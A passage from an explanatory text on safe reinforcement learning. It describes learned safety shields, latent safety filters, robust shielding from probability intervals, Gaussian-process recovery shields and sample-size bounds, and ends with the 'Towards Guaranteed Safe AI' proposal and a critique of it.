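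SafeDreamer combines a world model with costs, an approach Huang and colleagues trace to a 2022 paper by LeCun. Its costs were low, but the researchers could not set the cost budget to zero when planning from images, because the learned cost model was not accurate enough. When they stopped training the model to reconstruct its observations, the agent's cost did not fall at all. When Latyshev and colleagues trained SPOWL's cost estimates on the lowest of several predictions, the agent underestimated its costs and committed dangerous violations.

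Engineers can remove one of the two sources of error by writing the cost function themselves. In SafeDreamer's tasks without camera input, Huang and colleagues calculated the cost from the model's reconstructed sensor readings instead of using the learned cost model, and could then set the budget to zero. The readings were still predictions, so the car on the icy road would remain a problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly says that world models in general can help an agent see danger earlier but do not replace a safety layer.

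## Shields built from a learned model

The shields described earlier need a hand-written safety model, but for many systems nobody can write one. For example, no simple equation describes how an open bag of sweets behaves in a robot's gripper. Engineers can instead learn the model from data and build the shield on it. The shield's calculations may still be exact, but they use an estimated model, so any guarantee depends on how wrong that model could be.

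### Simulating the future before each action

One approach, latent shielding, uses a world model like DreamerV3's. Before each action, the system simulates many futures in the model's latent space and blocks the action if too many of them contain a violation. Goodall and Belardinelli developed a version called approximate model-based shielding and presented a successor in *RECREG* (2026).

RECREG trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy only to avoid violations. When the task policy proposes an action, the system simulates $m$ futures that start with that action and then follow the backup policy for $H$ steps. If $k$ of them contain a predicted violation, the estimated risk is $k/m$. The system takes the proposed action if the estimated risk is at most a threshold $\epsilon_t$. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action. Like the vehicle's stopping rule, this test checks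 whether the agent could still avoid a violation after the proposed action.

A threshold for a single decision does not limit the risk of a long run, as the robot with the 1% shortcut showed. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore require the thresholds to add up to at most $\epsilon$. They prove that the probability of a violation is then at most $\epsilon$, whatever the task policy does. The proof assumes that the risk estimates are correct, that the backup policy is safe enough from the start, and that any excessive risk shows up within $H$ steps.

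Their tests with images did not meet the condition on the thresholds. In the Atari game Seaquest, one safety rule required the submarine to surface only with a diver on board, never run out of oxygen and never be hit. Another required it to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The threshold was 0.01 per step, and an episode can last 27,000 steps. The thresholds could therefore add up to 270, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Limiting the risk to 1% per episode would require a threshold of about 1 in 2.7 million. By the 3-in-$n$ bound, confirming such a small risk would require simulating about 8 million futures without a violation before every action.

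Over five runs with each rule, RECREG earned more reward than both approximate model-based shielding and DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty, and had a low violation rate. Playing well mostly means following the first rule, so DreamerV3 with no safety constraint also rarely broke it. The second rule is therefore the better test of the shield.

Goodall and Belardinelli also tested versions without neural networks on small environments, where the agent can store a value for every state and action. Over ten runs of each, the shield reached its target safety probability in almost all cases. Most of the failures were in the larger environments, where estimation and exploration were harder.

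### Safety filters that work from camera images

A system can learn in advance which latent states still allow it to avoid failure, instead of simulating futures at every step. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) do this in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. Their latent safety filters are meant for failures that are easy to recognise in an image but hard to define in equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag.

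A classifier trained on labelled examples gives each latent state $z$ a score $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the state is a failure. With $f$ as the learned dynamics function, the filter then learns a value

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

The value $V(z)$ is the lowest score $\ell$ the robot will ever reach from $z$ onwards if it acts as safely as possible. The vehicle moving at speed 3 with no free cells ahead has not crashed yet, so its score $\ell$ would be positive, but its value $V$ would be negative because it can no longer avoid a crash. When the policy's action would lead to a value that is too low, the filter replaces it with a safer action.

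The equation serves the same purpose for latent states as the elimination procedure did for the vehicle. But the classifier, the dynamics and the value are all learned approximations, so a positive value does not prove that a state is safe. Nakamura and colleagues used the filter to keep a robot arm from spilling a bag's contents or toppling cluttered objects, including when a person controlled the arm remotely.

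Such a filter can be confidently wrong about situations missing from its training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) add an estimate of the world model's uncertainty, and the filter steers the robot away from states where the uncertainty is too high. They set the cut-off with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to choose a threshold that only a small share of similar cases should exceed. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but does not ensure that the filter flags every unfamiliar one.

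### What it costs to measure one probability

If the states are few enough to count, statistics can put a limit on the model's error. Suppose the vehicle's brakes fail with an unknown probability $p$, and engineers estimate it by the share $\hat p$ of failures in $n$ independent attempts. By Hoeffding's inequality,

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The right-hand side is at most $\delta$ when

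$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The engineers need $\ln(40)/0.0002$, or about 18,400, attempts for their estimate to be within 0.01 of the true probability with 95% confidence. Goodall and Belardinelli use the same formula to decide how many futures a shield should simulate.

Making an estimate ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many samples, about 1.8 million. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% instead takes only four times as many.

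Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number of samples needed. An exact calculation gives just under 10,000 even for a probability near one half, which is the hardest case. Estimating the probability of a rare failure takes fewer still, as the 3-in-$n$ bound shows.

But a safety model contains many probabilities. The vehicle has 1,000 states and three choices of speed in each, so engineers might have to measure 3,000 failure rates. For Hoeffding's inequality to cover all of them at once with 95% confidence, each rate would need about 58,500 samples, for a total of about 175 million. Engineers could measure a single rate if they assumed that the brakes fail equally often at every speed and distance, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption.

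Errors also accumulate over time. In Goodall and Belardinelli's analysis, keeping the error in the estimated risk over $H$ steps within $\varepsilon$ requires an error of at most $\varepsilon/H$ in each transition. With 30 steps and an allowed error of 0.01, each probability has to be accurate to about 0.0003. Estimating a single probability that accurately takes 16.6 million samples by Hoeffding's inequality.

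### Planning for the worst case the data allow

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build a shield from a range for each transition probability instead of a single estimate. Suppose a vehicle's brakes failed in 10 of 1,000 attempts and the limit on risk is 1.5%. A shield using the single estimate of 1% would let the vehicle rely on its brakes, but a robust shield would not, because the 95% interval, about 0.5% to 1.8%, extends above the limit. If there were 100 failures in 10,000 attempts, the interval would narrow to between 0.8% and 1.2%, and the robust shield would also let the vehicle rely on its brakes.

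To extend this to many steps, the shield imagines an adversary that picks the worst probabilities within the ranges. It computes a bound $\beta(s)$ on the probability of a violation when the agent acts as safely as possible:

$$\beta(s) = \min_a \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\beta(s').$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains every set of transition probabilities that fits the ranges, and $\beta(s) = 1$ where the safety condition is already broken.

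The agent starts with a risk budget. With each action, it sets a budget for each possible next state, which must be at least $\beta$ for that state. The shield accepts the choice if the average of these budgets is within the current budget even under the worst-case probabilities. This settles in advance where the agent may take risks, as Heck and colleagues' two-room environment requires.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie within the ranges, every policy the shield accepts stays within the limit. Under further conditions, the shield also causes almost no loss of reward compared with the best policy that is safe for every model in the ranges.

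The guarantee therefore depends on both the confidence in the ranges and the risk limit. If these are 95% and 1%, there may be a 5% chance that the data were misleading and the limit does not hold. Before the data are collected, the strongest guarantee is that a run has at most about a 6% chance of breaking the condition. Raising the confidence well above 99% would reduce this to about 1%, and takes relatively few extra samples.

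Data alone also can't show that an outcome is impossible. Brakes that never locked in 10,000 attempts might still lock once in a million. The method therefore requires either a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability for every possible transition. With a minimum of 1%, about 370 identical outcomes in a row rule out any other outcome at 95% confidence.

The researchers tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world and Pac-Man. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action from a simulator and averaged the results over three runs. Whenever they could build a robust shield, it met the required safety probability. With a small or moderate number of samples, the shield based on single estimates often missed that probability, though it often earned high rewards. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples gave ranges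 too wide to build any robust shield that met the requirement. With more samples, rewards came close to those of a shield built from the true probabilities. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, so the experiments check the proof only roughly and cannot measure small risks precisely.

### A backup controller and a model of its own uncertainty

Counting transitions does not work for a machine that moves continuously, because the machine almost never returns to exactly the same state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The uncertainty grows as the system moves away from the states in its data.

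Engineers supply a simple backup controller and a region where that controller is known to keep the system indefinitely. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the system took the action and then followed the backup controller for $N$ steps. For each predicted step, it calculates a region that should contain the true state with high probability. The shield allows the action only if all these regions are within the safety limits and the last one is entirely inside the engineers' region. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

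Each decision has an allowed risk $\epsilon_t$, and the probability that a whole run stays safe is at least one minus the sum of these risks. For a simulated hopping robot, the researchers set $\epsilon_t$ to 0.0001 over 1,000 steps, which guarantees safety with at least 90% probability. The proof requires the true dynamics to be smooth, random disturbances to stay within known bounds, and the Gaussian process to be well calibrated, meaning that its real errors match its predicted uncertainty.

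The guarantee may also be too optimistic. The formula sets the size of each region as if the state were a single number. In cart-pole, whose state has four numbers, a region meant to miss the true state 0.01% of the time would miss it about 0.8% of the time. A miss does not always mean a violation, because the safety limits can lie well outside the region.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared this recovery shield with two methods that limit expected cost, CPO and a Lagrangian version of the learning algorithm PPO. The table gives average returns and the share of safe runs at the end of training for five of the ten tasks, over five training runs.

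| Task | Recovery shield: return, safe | CPO: return, safe | Lagrangian PPO: return, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, target speed | 30.7, 100% | 152.0, 98.0% | 171.0, 81.1% |
| Mountain car | 91.3, 100% | −30.4, 99.5% | 73.2, 88.4% |
| Obstacle course 2 | 22.9, 100% | 15.3, 93.9% | 34.2, 0% |
| Obstacle course 3 | 4.7, 100% | 8.6, 90.0% | 33.4, 14.8% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000, 100% | 1,005, 97.6% | 624, 0% |

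The shield reached 100% in the other five tasks as well. But these figures exclude early training, when the Gaussian process was poorly calibrated and violations occurred. Two earlier shields also reached 100% everywhere, though they had the exact dynamics and ran without noise.

The comparison favours the recovery shield because CPO and PPO had no backup controller. In the hopping task, the shield overrode the learned policy at every step, so the backup controller chose every action and the robot earned its 1,000 points by staying upright. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that performance depends on the quality of the backup controller and the size of the region it can protect, and that finding large enough regions for complex machines is an unsolved problem.

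### Learned critics and risk budgets

A shield can also work without a model of transitions. In *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025), a neural network called a cost critic estimates the lowest expected future cost after each action. The agent has a budget for future cost, and if its policy would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimate.

Suppose the remaining budget is 5, the policy's preferred action has an expected cost of 8, and the safest action has an expected cost of 2. Ignoring discounting, the shield takes each action half of the time, for an average expected cost of 5. Because it still takes the costlier action half of the time, the shield enforces a constraint on expected cost, like those in the previous section, rather than a hard constraint.

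The guarantee depends on the critic's largest error $\Delta$ over all states and actions. If the initial budget is $d$ and $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs, the expected discounted cost is at most

$$d + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 0.1, the second term is 20. A budget of 10 would then guarantee only that the expected cost stays below 30. Engineers also can't measure $\Delta$ with an ordinary test set, because the largest error may be in a state the test set doesn't include.

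ProSh did better in experiments than this bound suggests. The researchers compared it with five other methods on six simulated robot tasks, with three runs of each and cost limits of 5 or 10. ProSh's average cost stayed below the limit throughout training in two running and hopping tasks, and after a short initial period in two tasks where a robot had to circle inside a boundary. In two tasks with hazards to avoid, its average cost was mostly within the limit, but some individual runs exceeded it. Only PPO-Saute, a method that adjusts rewards based on the remaining budget, was consistently safe in those two tasks, and it earned almost no reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use "absolute safety" for some of ProSh's results to mean that cost stayed below the limit, which still allows some violations.

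*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned critic with rules written by people. The rules define which single steps are unsafe, such as driving into a square with a pedestrian. The critic learns to estimate how likely a longer manoeuvre, such as driving to the next junction, is to finish without an unsafe step. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each manoeuvre by this estimate, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

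This makes unsafe manoeuvres less likely but does not rule them out. If the policy chooses a risky shortcut 90% of the time and a safe detour 10% of the time, and the critic gives them safety probabilities of 0.1 and 1, the shielded policy still takes the shortcut 47% of the time.

Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city, with ten runs on each of two maps. On one map, the vehicle sometimes repeated its previous move instead of making the one the agent chose. There, a critic that learned during training reduced violations by 75% compared with a shield that checked only the next step, and a critic trained beforehand reduced them by 98%. On the other, larger map, the critic that learned during training reduced violations by 83% compared with a Lagrangian method, and almost no violations occurred with the pretrained critic. The researchers assumed that the rules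 were correct and that the sensors never made mistakes.

### Where the data on danger come from

A learned shield needs data about the outcomes it is supposed to prevent. To measure a crash rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point, engineers would need about 38,000 trials, about 380 of which would be crashes. RECREG's guarantee for a learned transition model requires the agent to try every action in every state many times, including the actions the shield should block. A shield that worked perfectly from the start would prevent the agent from collecting the data the proof needs.

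Some of the methods do not prevent every violation. The Gaussian-process shield allowed violations while its model was still learning, which is harmless in a simulated cart-pole task but could destroy a real machine.

Most engineers get their data from a simulator. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used one to sample every state and action for robust shielding, so their guarantee applies to the simulator's probabilities. If the simulated brakes work better than the real ones, the intervals may not contain the real failure rate, however many samples the engineers draw. Engineers still have to build the braking simulator from known physics or from measurements of real brakes.

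Training the model on recordings of people doing the task causes no new accidents, but the recordings contain few accidents because competent people rarely have them. Near misses help only if the model can correctly predict what would have happened a moment later. Engineers can safely stage some failures, such as a robot arm spilling a bag in a laboratory, but they can't safely stage a collision between a car and a pedestrian.

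Prior knowledge can replace some of the data. Ascari and colleagues' rules define which steps are unsafe, so the critic only has to learn which manoeuvres lead to them. The backup controller in the Gaussian-process method gives the agent a safe starting region, from which it can explore outward as long as the model predicts it can return. But engineers have to establish that the region is safe before the Gaussian process has learned anything, which requires some of the same knowledge as writing a shield by hand.

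### Plans that exploit errors in the model

As with LeCun's guardrails, a planner tends to choose plans whose danger its model has underestimated. Suppose a planner compares 100 routes past an obstacle and the shield requires a clearance of 1 metre. Every route's true clearance is 0.6 metres, but the model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. Each route has only a 2.3% chance of appearing to meet the requirement. If the errors are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 100 appears to meet it, and the planner will pick such a route. A safety margin can reduce this effect, though it has drawbacks.

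Adding a margin of three standard deviations raises the required predicted clearance to 1.6 metres and reduces this probability to about 3 in 100,000. However, the shield then also blocks about 70% of routes with a true clearance of 1.5 metres, even though they are safe.

A policy trained inside a world model, like a planner, moves towards high predicted rewards, including ones that are high only because the model has missed a danger. Goodall and Belardinelli warn in *RECREG* that if a shield mistakenly allows dangerous actions early in training, the task policy can get stuck proposing them because of their high reward. They therefore assign blocked actions a value of zero. This discourages the policy from proposing those actions once the shield has recognised the danger, but has no effect on dangers that the model still misses.

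### Situations unlike the training data

All the statistical guarantees above assume that the environment stays the same. Suppose engineers test a vehicle's brakes 20,000 times on dry roads and record 20 failures. The 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.06% to 0.15%. If the brakes then fail half the time on ice, the interval is no use for predicting failures there, and more tests on dry roads would only narrow it around the dry-road rate.

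A Gaussian process or a group of neural networks can sometimes detect that a situation is unfamiliar, but only if the difference shows up in its inputs. If the vehicle's state includes only its speed and distance, an icy road and a dry one can give the model the same input. The model has plenty of data for that speed and distance, so its estimated uncertainty is low. A camera might show the ice, but a neural network can also make confident predictions about images unlike those it was trained on. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy tried to address this problem.

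The system can also compare its predictions with what happens, as in the cruise-control example, but this helps only if the first mismatch appears while there is still room to stop.

### Whether the policy and the shield fail together

A shield reduces risk more when its errors are unrelated to the policy's. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous action in one situation out of 100, and the shield misses one dangerous action out of 100. If the errors are independent, a dangerous action gets through in one situation out of 10,000. If the shield fails in exactly the situations where the policy does, the rate stays at one in 100.

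The shield and the policy are likely to make related errors because, in both RECREG with DreamerV3 and the Gaussian-process method, the policy trains inside the same learned model that the shield uses to check it. If the model fails to predict that an action will cause a collision, the policy learns to treat the action as good, and the shield does not block it. The experiments measure how often the complete system fails, but not how often the shield misses the dangers that the policy has misjudged.

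Training a separate network for the shield only partly keeps it from repeating the policy's mistakes. ProSh's cost critic is separate from the networks trained to maximize reward, so random differences in training may lead to different mistakes. But they all learn from the same record of the agent's experience, so if a danger is missing from that record, none of them is trained on it. A shield trained on different data, from different sensors, would share fewer causes of error with the policy. So would a shield based on handwritten rules, though the people who write the rules could overlook the same unusual situations as the people who chose the training data.

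Researchers could measure how much the shield's errors depend on those of the policy's model by comparing the shield's miss rate on dangers the model has underestimated with its miss rate on dangerous actions in general. If the first rate is much higher, multiplying the two error rates would understate how often both fail together.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying a similar idea to AI systems in general. The design has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

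They argue that tests cover only some situations and a capable system might behave differently in others, whereas a proof covers every situation the model allows. A proof may be hard to find, but a small, simple program can check it, so people don't have to trust the AI system that found it.

Robust shielding is a small working example of the design. Its world model is the set of transition probabilities, its specification is a temporal-logic formula with a limit on risk, and its verifier is the calculation of $\beta$ and the theorem. Alessandro Abate co-wrote both papers.

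Critics doubt that the approach can extend to the most serious dangers from AI. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, and that these dangers are too complex to model accurately. To prove that an AI system's advice on biology would never help anyone make a weapon, for example, a verifier would need a world model that predicts what people do with the advice. Writing the specification is also difficult. "The tank never overflows" is easy to express in logic, but "nobody is seriously harmed" requires a definition of harm and of which harms the system caused.

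Supporters can answer that the model does not have to predict everything. The water tank's shield guaranteed that the tank would not overflow even though the outflow was uncertain. A cautious model of a power grid or a chemical plant could work the same way, and AI systems could help engineers write it. This reply is strong for machines with a few measurable limits but weaker for a general assistant that talks to millions of people, because a model that allowed for everything they might do would forbid almost every answer.

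By 2026, research on learned shields had achieved parts of the proposal on a small scale. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can prove a limit on risk when they have a finite safety model of the environment and a simulator to sample from. Latent safety filters can handle camera images and objects that nobody has modelled by hand, but they have no comparable proof.
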